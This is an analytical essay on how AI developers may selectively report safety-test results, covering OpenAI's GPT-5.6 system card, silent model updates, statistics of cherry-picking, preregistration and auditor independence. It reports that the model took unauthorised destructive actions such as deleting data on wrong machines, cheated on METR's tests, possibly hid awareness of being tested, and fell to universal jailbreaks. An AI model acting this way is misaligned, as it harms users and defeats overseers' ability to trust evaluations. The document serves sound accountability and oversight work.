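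The omission of the cyber range is more suspicious. GPT-5.5 had passed nearly every scenario, and a perfect score by GPT-5.6 would have been alarming. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) still included the range in May, so OpenAI apparently stopped reporting it within about two months. It may have dropped the range because it had become too easy, but it gave that explanation for Monorepo-Bench and could have done the same here.

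However, the July card still showed that GPT-5.6 was good at hacking. OpenAI gave all three models its "High" rating for cyber capability, one level below "Critical". It also published results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Sol broke into the institute's own simulated corporate network from start to finish in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Results from the missing range would probably have added little to this evidence.

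The biochemistry test is harder to judge. OpenAI had decided in advance to investigate further if a model gained 30 points over the previous one, and GPT-5.5 gained far less. OpenAI left out GPT-5.6's result, which could have been either a reassuringly small gain or a worryingly large one. The right mark is therefore "unknown", as it is for CAISI, which may not have tested GPT-5.6 at all.

OpenAI lowered the protein threshold and raised the DNA threshold. On a test for a dangerous ability, a lower threshold is stricter because a less capable model will cross it, so the protein threshold became stricter and the DNA threshold more lenient. OpenAI based both on a survey of 20 outside experts and the judgement of its own specialists, which is a respectable reason. But someone who reads only the July card can't tell that either threshold moved. The card's text says that Sol is below the new DNA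 threshold of 90%, so a reviewer should look up the score in the results table to see if it would also have been below the old threshold of 80%.

A reviewer should also check whether old models' scores have changed, because a different baseline can create apparent progress or hide real progress. Apollo Research measured how often models remarked that someone seemed to be testing their behaviour. Sol did so in 16% of samples. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5's rate as 22.1% in April but 43% in the July card, so Sol's rate is about 6 points lower than the first figure and 27 points lower than the second. The April figure counted only "moderate-or-higher" awareness, and Apollo may have used different versions of GPT-5.5 or different tasks, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. It does warn that the lower rate isn't clearly good news, since Sol may have become better at hiding such thoughts.

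Another baseline changed between the two cards. The UK institute's result for GPT-5.5 on the simulated corporate network was 1 success in 10 attempts in April and 2 in 10 in July. The change can be read as working against OpenAI's interest in looking safe, because the higher figure makes GPT-5.5 look more capable, or for it, because Sol's improvement looks slightly smaller. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be luck.

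Some tests kept the same name after their content changed. In April, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 16 attempts at each hacking challenge and estimated its chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts. In July, OpenAI switched to 63 harder challenges, chosen because an older model had rarely solved them, and didn't state the number of attempts in its written description. Sol still scored 96.7%, but this can't be compared with GPT-5.5's April score because the challenges, and possibly the number of attempts, were different.

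OpenAI also merged its "hate" and "harassment" tests, saying that they overlapped. This is sensible, but merged scores can hide opposite trends. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the share of acceptable responses rose from 79.0% to 82.2% for harassment and fell from 94.3% to 86.8% for hate. (OpenAI blamed the fall on requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow.)

A developer can recommend one test and still report the others. In July, OpenAI recommended HealthBench Professional as the most informative of its four HealthBench tests. Sol had improved by 8.7 points on that test, compared with 1.6 or less on the others. If OpenAI had published only that result, a reviewer would have had good reason to suspect selection, but it published all four "for completeness".

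OpenAI also reported plenty of bad news about GPT-5.6. As a coding agent, Sol more often took serious actions without its users' authorisation, such as deleting data from the wrong virtual machines, though it still did so rarely. It was slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at handling the most dangerous biology requests safely. METR caught Sol cheating so often that it didn't consider one of its main measurements robust. The UK institute found universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests, in every round of its cyber tests, often within hours. The jailbreak finding is deep in the card, and the six-point summary at the top mentions outside testing but omits it.

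Overall, the changes don't form a pattern of hiding bad results. OpenAI should explain why the cyber range and the biochemistry test disappeared, and it should have printed the old thresholds beside the new ones. A reviewer would learn more by asking the company about these changes than by rereading the cards.

### Is the missing result in another document?

A result that is missing from the main report may be in a linked one. Xu, Wang and Tan (2026), in *ES-Trace*, measured how much this matters for 26 models that can write code. They scored what the publishers disclosed about 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, such as energy use, privacy and the pay of the people who label data. The average score rose from 1.77 out of 5 with the model cards alone to 2.82 when they also followed the links, and the share of items with no evidence fell from 55% to 34%.

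Reading the linked documents can even reverse an apparent trend. Xu and colleagues looked for large changes in disclosure between consecutive releases. They found 14 declines and 7 improvements using only the model cards, but 7 declines and 16 improvements when they included the linked documents. A reviewer who read only the cards would have wrongly concluded that publishers were becoming less open overall.

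A reviewer can also find omissions by following the links in model cards. None of the model cards for OLMo, a series of open models, gives carbon emissions, so a reviewer who reads only the cards would see no change in reporting. The linked technical reports give emissions for the first two generations but not for the third.

However, a linked document may describe the wrong model. The StarCoder2 paper gives emissions for two smaller versions and leaves the figure for the largest one until later, but a careless reader, or a program, could record emissions as reported for the largest version too. Two Qwen model cards link to software pages that their owner has since renamed and that now describe a newer model. The reviewer therefore has to check which version each result belongs to before using it to fill a gap.

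The study covers ethical sourcing, not safety tests, and Xu and colleagues used a language model for scoring, which matched human judgement exactly about three-quarters of the time. The exact gains may not carry over to system cards, but OpenAI's cards have the same structure. The GPT-5.6 card contains only OpenAI's summary of METR's findings and links to the full report, and it refers readers to older cards for some of its threat models.

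Cards also change after publication. On 3 August, almost four weeks after the GPT-5.6 launch, OpenAI added results from an automated attacker to the section on prompt injection. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index page lists several addenda to its GPT-6 cards. A reviewer should save a dated copy of each document, since the developer may later fill a gap or remove a result.

### Is the tested version the one people use?

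Even a complete set of results is little help if it describes a different model from the one users get. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines whether outsiders can check this at nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A "silent update" is an undisclosed change that affects how a system behaves for users. The company might retrain the model, or it might change a filter, the hidden instructions the model receives, or the rules for which model handles a request.

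Seven of the nine companies published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one tested. Only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested, but Abraham and Bucknall gave it partial credit because some of its figures for dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal versions. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 uses the names "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" and doesn't connect them to the dated version name that developers see when they buy access.

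A model can change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Better labelling is possible. The hosting company Replicate identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents, so any change to the contents changes the code.

This shows only that outsiders can't rule out companies testing one model and selling another, not that companies do it. One person assigned all the scores, although a co-author then checked them against the evidence. The study used only public information, and a regulator might be able to get more.

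In the worked example, OpenAI disclosed two mismatches itself. SecureBio had tested versions of GPT-5.5 that differed slightly from the released one and planned to repeat the tests. The second, more serious mismatch involved the UK institute, which took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify that the final ones worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem. A reviewer should therefore mark the institute's test of the final safeguards as "not run", whatever OpenAI's other testers found.

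A mismatch between the tested and released versions can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant's dangerous abilities with the model set to reason at length, but users get a version that reasons only briefly. This is the cautious choice because it shows what the model could do if someone found a way to make it reason longer.

### Could chance explain the choice?

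When outsiders have tested a model on benchmarks that its developer left out, a reviewer can check whether the developer reported the ones on which the model did best. Suppose independent scores exist for 12 safety tests and the developer reported four. The reviewer ranks the 12 by how well the model did compared with rival models, because raw scores on different tests aren't comparable. If the four reported tests are exactly the model's four best, chance is an unlikely explanation, because there are 495 ways to choose four tests from 12 and a random choice would pick this set only 0.2% of the time.

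This works even if the selection is imperfect. Suppose the reported tests rank first, second, fourth and sixth. Those ranks add up to 13, while a random choice would average 26. Only seven of the 495 possible choices total 13 or less, so the probability of getting a total that low by chance is still only 1.4%.

The calculation assumes that the developer was equally likely to choose any four tests, but developers usually choose tests by subject. Suppose the 12 tests are four on prompt injection, four on bias and four on dangerous chemistry, and the model's four best results are all on prompt injection. A developer that picked one subject at random and reported every test on it would report the four best results one time in three. The reviewer can partly correct for this by comparing tests within a subject, but this leaves fewer tests to compare. If the developer reported two of five tests,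 even a random choice would pick the two best results 10% of the time.

A reviewer who applies this check to many developers can get false alarms. If 100 developers each chose four of 12 tests at random, there would be an 18% chance that at least one reported exactly its four best results. The reviewer should therefore disclose how many reports they checked, because presenting only the suspicious ones would also be selective reporting.

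### Correcting for selection, or testing again

Komiyama and Maehara (2018), in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, studied how selection affects p-values. In their example, someone who wants to show that a new method is better than an old one has results on many datasets and publishes only the best. If the new method is no better and there are 12 datasets, there is a 46% chance that at least one will make it look significantly better.

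A rule requiring more results can make this problem worse. If someone always publishes the best third of their results, the published average will be about one standard deviation too high, however many results there are. But the average needed for significance falls as the number of published results grows, from 0.82 standard deviations with four results to 0.16 with 100. With enough results, someone who hides the worst two-thirds is almost certain to get a significant average.

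A reviewer can calculate the p-value as if the developer had published only its best results. Suppose the developer reports four results that average one standard deviation above zero. The ordinary p-value is 0.023, which counts as significant. But if these are the best four of 12, their average would be at least that high about half the time even with no real effect, so the corrected p-value is about 0.5.

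Komiyama and Maehara point out two drawbacks of this method. The reviewer has to know how many results the developer could choose from, which the developer usually hasn't disclosed. The correction also penalizes honest developers. A developer that picked its four tests at random and got the same average would also get a p-value of about 0.5, even if its model really was better.

One group of researchers prefers to have an inspector retest the method on randomly chosen datasets and compare the new average with the published one. They tried this with two standard methods on 66 datasets. Gradient-boosted trees did better on average, but publishing only the five datasets that most favoured logistic regression made logistic regression look significantly better (p = 0.0026). An inspector who drew five datasets at random detected the bias in 959 of 1,000 trials.

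Safety tests would often be harder to inspect. In the example with four published results, suppose the inspector's new tests average zero. The difference isn't quite significant with four new tests (p = 0.08), but it is with 12 (p = 0.04). The tests also have to measure roughly the same thing, such as resistance to prompt injection. Otherwise, a difference between the averages may only mean that the inspector tested something else.

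A reviewer also needs permission to test a model. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of their nine companies had terms of service that forbid benchmarking or restrict competing uses in a way that could include benchmarking. A company may have a legitimate reason to stop rivals from copying its model, but the same terms could discourage an independent reviewer.

Two popular checks from other sciences rarely suit safety tests. A p-curve shows how the significant p-values in a set of studies are distributed. Real effects tend to produce many very small p-values, so a cluster just below 0.05 suggests p-hacking. But most safety results are scores without p-values. A funnel plot compares the results of small and large studies of the same question. If the small studies that found no effect are missing, the plot is lopsided. But a system card usually has only one result for each question, so a reviewer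 can't use a funnel plot to check it.

Some safety results come with significance tests. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI compared Sol's rates of unwanted behaviour with GPT-5.5's, using a lenient significance threshold of 10% and no correction for the number of comparisons. This is a reasonable way to look for deterioration, though it would be a bad way to prove an improvement. The tests flagged a rise in forbidden sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, along with some improvements.

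### What does silence imply?

When no outside scores exist, a reviewer has to decide how to interpret a developer's silence. Two economics papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), give a simple argument for assuming the worst.

Suppose every developer has a safety score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely. Developers can hide their scores but can't fake them, and readers know that every developer has one. If readers assume a silent developer has the average score, 50, every developer with more than 50 will publish. Those still silent then average 25, so those with more than 25 will publish too. This continues until only the developer with the worst score has no reason to publish, and readers are right to treat silence as a score of about zero.

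Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that the argument breaks down if readers don't know whether the evidence exists. A developer with a bad score can then hide among those that never ran the test. Say that each developer has a score with probability q. It will publish if its score is above the value that readers give to silence, which is an average over the developers with no score and those hiding a low one. For scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, the cutoff is:

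100 × √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q))

| Chance that a developer has a score (q) | It hides scores below | Share of silent developers that are hiding a score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 47 | 11% |
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 90% | 24 | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% |

A developer's silence about a test is a bad sign if nearly all developers run that test, but if few do, most of the silent ones have no result to hide. Finding out whether a developer ran the test therefore helps a reviewer a lot, even without the score, because it separates "run but unreported" from "unknown".

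A developer's past testing can help a reviewer detect selection. OpenAI already had the cyber range and had used it on several models, so it is more likely to have a GPT-5.6 result for that test than for one it has never mentioned. Its silence about the range is therefore stronger evidence of selection, but it is far from conclusive because OpenAI may have retired the range before testing GPT-5.6.

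Both arguments leave out some things that matter in AI. Dye treats having evidence as a matter of luck, but a developer may have avoided a test because it expected a bad score. Asking whether a result exists wouldn't expose this kind of selection.

Developers can also have an innocent reason to withhold information, such as security, which may be why Anthropic kept some examples from the public. OpenAI likewise developed four scenarios for new biological threats and showed them only to selected outsiders, but that restriction is little evidence of how well its safeguards worked. Reviewers also have to notice an omission before they can count it against a developer.

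### Mistakes the procedure can make

A reviewer's most common mistake will probably be to assume that a company chose its tests for their results when it chose them for their relevance. A company that sells a coding assistant has good reason to test it thoroughly for prompt injection and to skip questions about medical advice. It has probably also worked hardest on prompt injection, so it will tend to score best on the most relevant tests. A reviewer who sees only the scores can't distinguish this from cherry-picking, but can check whether the chosen tests fit the safety claim. Prompt-injection tests alone can support a claim that the assistant resists prompt injection, but not a claim that it is safe in general.

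The reviewer's list can be as selective as the developer's. Someone who distrusts a company can fill the list with obscure tests that nobody would expect it to run, then complain that most are missing. Publishing the list before looking at the results makes this harder. Having a second reviewer draw up a list independently also helps, because a test that appears on both lists is harder to dismiss as irrelevant.

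The statistical checks will seldom be possible because they need outside scores for the tests a developer left out. Reuel and colleagues found that two or more parties rarely report scores for the same model and benchmark. The tests outsiders can run are also mostly public, so a developer that wanted to hide a bad result would be safer hiding one from a private test, where no independent score will appear.

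The procedure finds nothing if a developer never mentions a test in any form. Suppose a company runs 20 private safety tests on its first model and publishes the best five. There is no earlier report to compare with and no outside tester to contradict it, so the other 15 tests never get onto the reviewer's list. OpenAI's two long system cards gave a reviewer plenty to question because they contained a lot to compare. If a company had published only one page each time, the same review might have found no discrepancies, so a reviewer should never rank developers by the number of discrepancies found.

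## What would leave developers less room to choose, and at what cost?

Most proposed remedies for selective citation would fix the choice of tests or tester before anyone knows the results, or give a trusted outsider the whole record. The best evidence for any of them comes from a randomised experiment on pollution audits in India.

### Preregistration

Preregistration means recording what a test will involve, how the tester will score it and what they will report, before anyone sees the results. For a model release, it could work like this:

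1. Before testing the final model, the developer writes down its safety claim, the tests that bear on it, the test setup and the results that would count against the claim.
2. It deposits this plan with an outside registry, which dates it.
3. It runs the tests.
4. In the release report, it publishes the plan, every planned result and its reasons for any departure from the plan.

A developer that did this could no longer quietly drop a test, switch metrics or move a threshold after seeing a score. It could still plan an easy set of tests, but readers would see that it had.

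*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), the reporting checklist for tests on chemical and biological weapons, recommends a small version of this, in which developers state which results would have overturned their conclusion and whether they registered those conditions beforehand. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues graded named such a result. If Google DeepMind had committed to treating Gemini 2.5 Pro as dangerous once it matched human experts on four of six tests, it would have had to change its conclusion or explain why the rule was wrong.

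A rule fixed in advance also reduces the effect of luck. Take the two systems from the earlier example, a good one with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests and an inadequate one with a 10% chance. Suppose both developers commit to reporting all ten results and calling their system safe only if it passes at least eight. The good system then meets the threshold 93% of the time, and the inadequate one less than once in a million attempts. Real tests overlap, so the rule would separate the two less cleanly, but an honest developer could publish a fluke failure without having to explain it away.

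*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for behavioural experiments on AI, such as tests of whether models share human biases. To show why one is needed, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to let an arbitrary number sway an estimate. The versions differed in the model, the prompt and the treatment of outliers, among other things. Some showed strong human-like anchoring, some showed none and some showed the reverse, so a researcher could have picked a version to support almost any conclusion. Vaccaro proposes that researchers register the exact model version, the prompts word for word, the number of retries and how they will handle refused or garbled answers.

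A developer can get around preregistration by running the tests first and registering the plan afterwards. Vaccaro quotes the economist John Horton and colleagues, who doubt that preregistration does much good when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make it more tempting to search for a good result. She would also require researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried before settling on the plan. Someone could understate the number, but the false statement would then be on record.

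This reply is only partly convincing for AI developers. They test unfinished versions of a model throughout training, so they'll have a fair idea of the final scores before they register anything. Registering the plan before training ends would help. Disclosing the earlier runs would also help, though outsiders couldn't check how many there were without the company's logs.

Plans also go out of date, which Vaccaro allows for with decision rules that researchers register in advance, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy goes above 90%. OpenAI could have registered such a rule for its cyber range, a set of simulated networks that it dropped from its GPT-5.6 card without explanation. Readers would then have known whether the range had simply become too easy.

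A developer that doesn't want rivals to read its plan could publish a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and release the plan itself at launch. But a developer could file ten plans this way and reveal only the most flattering one, so the registry would have to publish how many plans each developer had filed.

STREAM covers only benchmarks, so trials with human volunteers need separate rules. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contains 33 guidelines for such trials. It lists analyzing results without a plan fixed in advance as one threat to a trial's conclusions, and sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims. That threshold makes sense when a company claims that its model helps students learn, but it could hide a real danger, like the correction in OpenAI's GPT-4 trial. A trial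 large enough to detect an effect 80% of the time at the usual threshold of 0.05 would detect it only about half the time at 0.005. The guidelines' emphasis on confidence intervals partly addresses this problem, because a wide interval shows that the trial couldn't rule out a dangerous effect.

### Registered plans still need checking

Vaccaro cites early evidence that preregistered studies find smaller effects and more often find no effect, as we would expect if preregistration reduces selection. This doesn't prove that it does, because more careful researchers may be more likely to preregister.

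Medicine has more experience with registration, with mixed results. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked 67 clinical trials published in five leading medical journals over about six weeks in 2015, comparing each article with the plan that the researchers had registered or published beforehand. They found discrepancies that they thought needed correcting in 58 articles (87%). On average, an article correctly reported 76% of its planned main outcomes and 55% of its secondary ones, and added about five outcomes without saying they were new.

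The COMPare team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Some of the researchers and editors rejected the criticism. Carelessness would also produce many of these discrepancies, so they don't show that anyone switched outcomes to get a better result. But all five journals had endorsed reporting guidelines that require authors to declare such changes, and their editors and reviewers had let most of these articles through.

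Without the registered plans, though, the COMPare team would have had nothing to compare the articles with. An AI registry would be useful for the same reason, provided that somebody compares the plans with the reports. Otherwise, registration could make a safety claim look more trustworthy than it is. Comparing a plan with a report takes hours or days, which is much less work than running the tests, and a reviewer could start from the plan instead of guessing which tests a developer might have run.

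### A required core of tests

Another remedy is to make all large developers run the same core set of tests and publish the results, or give a reason for each omission. This would limit their choice of benchmark, and also their choice of test setup if the rules fixed the number of attempts and the safeguards. Customers could then compare models, which they mostly can't do now. The EU's Code of Practice partly does this by specifying four risks that signatories must always assess.

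*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, suggests what a core test might look like and what could go wrong with it. It tested eight models whose weights anyone can download, giving each the same 264 hazardous prompts, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

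If a test is compulsory, developers will train their models to do well on it. Keeping the questions secret helps, and MLCommons already divides the more than 24,000 prompts per language in its general safety benchmark into a public practice set and a private official one. But secrecy doesn't prevent narrower forms of preparation. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbreaks than to the plain prompts. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including real robustness and errors by the automated judges. Another possibility is that the models had learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. Such a model would score well but refuse harmless requests, so a core set should also measure needless refusals.

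A fixed core can also miss the risks that matter most. The MLCommons benchmark covers single text messages, not long conversations or agents that use tools, though many of the worst prompt-injection results come from agents. If a law had adopted it as the only required security test, a developer could have complied without reporting anything about agents. Maple and colleagues argue that a benchmark meant for regulators or buyers must come with an explanation of why each kind of attack is included or excluded and what is left uncovered. They did this for their own results, leaving out one of their twelve attacks and explaining that a limitation of the automated evaluator affected it.

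Finally, tests can stop being useful faster than legislators can replace them, so a standing body would have to replace them regularly. Ideally, it would run the old and new tests together for one round so that readers could still follow the trend. The body would need experts, many of whom work for the companies concerned. Contributors to the MLCommons benchmark, for example, include staff from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia.

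A longer list of required tests makes these problems worse. With a short list, developers would have more time and money for tests suited to their own products, and the body in charge would have fewer tests to keep secret and replace. The rule about explaining omissions would be very important, because a required test will sometimes be irrelevant or broken, and readers can't judge an omission without knowing the reason for it.

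### What happened when factories couldn't pick their auditors

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit a factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

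*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the audit system didn't work. Factories typically paid less for an audit than the required measurements would have cost, so auditors were probably inventing some readings. In 29% of cases, the auditor falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit, often just below it.

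Duflo and colleagues then worked with the state regulator to try a different system for two years. All 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions took part, and 233 of them were randomly assigned to the new system, according to 3ie, a research funder that supported the study. The table lists the four changes and a possible counterpart for each in AI.

| | In Gujarat | Possible counterpart in AI |
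|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Random assignment | A regulator assigns an evaluator from a list of qualified ones |
| Pay | A flat fee from a common pool, enough to cover real measurements | Developers pay into a shared fund |
| Checking | Unannounced repeat measurements by an independent agency, with a 20% probability | A second evaluator reruns a random sample of tests |
| Reward | In the second year, more pay for accurate readings | More pay when the rerun confirms the results |

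The share of readings that falsely showed compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

Some auditors worked in both groups at once, and they reported more truthfully at factories under the new system than at those that had hired them directly. The new system therefore didn't work just by bringing in more honest people. In Gujarat, the same firm could be fairly reliable or quite unreliable depending on who chose and paid it. This matters for AI because discussions of audits often focus on whether a particular evaluator is trustworthy.

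Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most, though they have some weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. A government that copied only the shared fund, for example, couldn't count on the same results. Duflo and colleagues also warn that their findings may not apply to other industries, and there are several reasons to think AI would be harder.

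The Gujarat auditors gave false readings, while AI developers' published scores seem mostly accurate, at least on the one popular benchmark that Epoch AI checked. The problem in AI is more often what developers choose to measure. Repeat measurements can show that a score is wrong, but not that the developer left out a more important test. Randomly assigning evaluators would therefore do little against selective citation unless the evaluators also chose the tests.

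The small number of AI audits and qualified evaluators is another difficulty. If each factory has a 20% chance of a repeat check, an auditor who invents readings at ten factories has an 89% chance of facing at least one. An AI evaluator with one large client a year would face only a 20% chance, so matching the 89% would require rechecking nearly every audit. If only two evaluators can test for biological risks, choosing between them at random does little to reduce the developer's influence, because both will want to stay on good terms with it.

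The regulator in Gujarat could also close a factory and cut off its water and electricity. But a developer in a purely voluntary scheme, such as the White House accord, could leave if it disliked its assigned auditor, so a law would probably have to require random assignment.

### Letting someone read everything

An outsider with access to all of a developer's tests could tell readers whether the published ones are representative. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving auditors secure access to models, training processes, governance records and staff. Auditors would also choose their own measures instead of only confirming the results of tests the company had picked.

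To guard against developers shopping for a lenient auditor, the plan includes standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. It also calls for an oversight body modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of US public companies, and for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. Staff at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the plan, and all three would be natural candidates for the auditing work.

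The plan has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the second is a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two aren't yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. So even a careful audit today can't guarantee that a developer has shown the auditor every test it ran.

Developers object that giving auditors deep access puts trade secrets and security at risk. Every extra person who reads a description of a jailbreak could leak it, and a rival could benefit from learning how a company trains its models. Proposed safeguards include letting only a few auditors read the most sensitive files, on the company's premises and under strict confidentiality agreements. AI could also summarise material that is too sensitive to share, although an auditor might hesitate to rely on a summary by the model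 under examination. Drug companies have long given the US regulator their full trial data and still compete, so full access need not destroy a company's advantage. But the drug regulator is a public agency with legal powers, while an AI evaluator usually depends on a contract that the company can decline to renew.

The MLCommons benchmark shows how an organisation can publish some of what it knows and share the rest only with trusted readers. MLCommons published the benchmark's methods, its scoring rules, the error rates of its automated judges, and each model's overall result. It withheld the attack prompts and the code because they could help attackers and developers could train against them. Authorised auditors and researchers can see the full record under controlled conditions, and one member organisation has already reviewed the attacks.

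MLCommons also withheld each model's results for particular hazards, such as weapons or hate, this time because they might be inaccurate. It had only 24 prompts per hazard. If a model responds unsafely to 10% of such prompts, an estimate from 24 of them has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and the judges make mistakes too. Maple and colleagues decided to publish results this sensitive only with proper margins of error, which they couldn't yet calculate.

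That is a respectable reason, but organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation will have to wait for a later version to see each model's results on that topic. Experts told MLCommons that those results would be valuable to these organisations. A developer could also use any of these reasons to hide a bad result. Unlike such a developer, MLCommons lists what it withheld and why, and keeps the evidence for others to inspect.

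McCaslin and colleagues suggest much the same for developers. If publishing a detail would be dangerous, the developer should give it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the release report. Even one sentence could be very informative, like METR's remark about the examples Anthropic withheld.

Readers also need to know how much the trusted reader could see and who paid for the review. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose that every evaluation report should cover who the auditors are, what they tested and how, what access they had, how they were selected and paid, and who reviewed their work. They scored 20 existing reports from 0 (no information) to 2 (thorough). The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for selection and pay.

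Thirteen of those 20 reports came from developers describing their own models, where the choice of auditor may seem irrelevant, but the other seven, by METR, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI safety institute, all scored zero on selection and pay. The scores measure only what a report discloses, so an evaluator with no conflict of interest gets a zero for not saying so. This makes an audit card about the easiest remedy available, since most evaluators could fill one in within a day. It wouldn't stop a developer from picking a friendly auditor or a narrow scope, but it would make either choice easier to notice.

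### Two plans for Congress

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of the US Congress. Under the draft, independent evaluators would check the leading developers' models and practices for catastrophic risks. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and would have to report an imminent danger to it within 72 hours, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

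Anthropic's draft bill would give developers a wide choice of testers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that evaluators could certify themselves without a licence or any standards to meet. The rival FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July, has requirements for both licensing and standards. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects that evaluators under Anthropic's draft would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

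The Gujarat experiment supports Bullock's worry. Banning fees that depend on the result is sensible, but a developer can still hire a different auditor next year, and auditors know this. The 72-hour rule is a better safeguard because it gives the evaluator a duty to someone other than the client. However, it applies only to imminent dangers, so it wouldn't cover an evaluator's suspicion that a developer had published only the best five of its 20 tests.

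Developers would also keep much of their influence over the tests. According to Hashim, the draft would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Each evaluator would have to decide on the tests itself, probably by negotiating with the company paying for them. The draft would override state laws such as California's SB 53, which makes developers publish their reasons when they change a safety framework. Critics also objected that the government would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a dangerous model.

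Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research. A government that can license evaluators can also use licences to punish companies it dislikes, and Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft partly to protect itself from a hostile administration. Strict licensing might also leave too few evaluators at first. But these risks are arguments for limiting how officials use their power over standards, whereas the draft denies them that power. After the criticism, Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it, and Stanciuc reports that it told lawmakers the same.

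A month later, Anthropic's chief executive published a more demanding outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It proposes laws based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the overall pace of AI development. Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's.

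That access could weaken a developer's control over the tests even if the developer picks the testers. An evaluator who can read internal results and talk to staff may find a test the company ran but didn't publish, whereas an outside contractor sees only what the contract covers. Anthropic chose the evaluators itself in the voluntary version it has already begun. If Congress turned the outline into a law, the evaluators' independence would depend largely on who the law allowed to select, pay and dismiss them.

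*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the outline was poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is shaping the rules to suit itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had raised a related objection to Amodei's earlier essay on the subject, asking whether the industry should police itself at all and noting that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down.

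Both objections have some merit. A rule requiring embedded evaluators would be easier for Anthropic to meet than for its rivals because it already has some, and a leading company has more to gain from a slower race than a company trying to catch up. But Amodei is asking for laws that would bind Anthropic too, and a self-interested proposal can still be a good one. Congress could keep the embedded evaluators but let someone else choose them.
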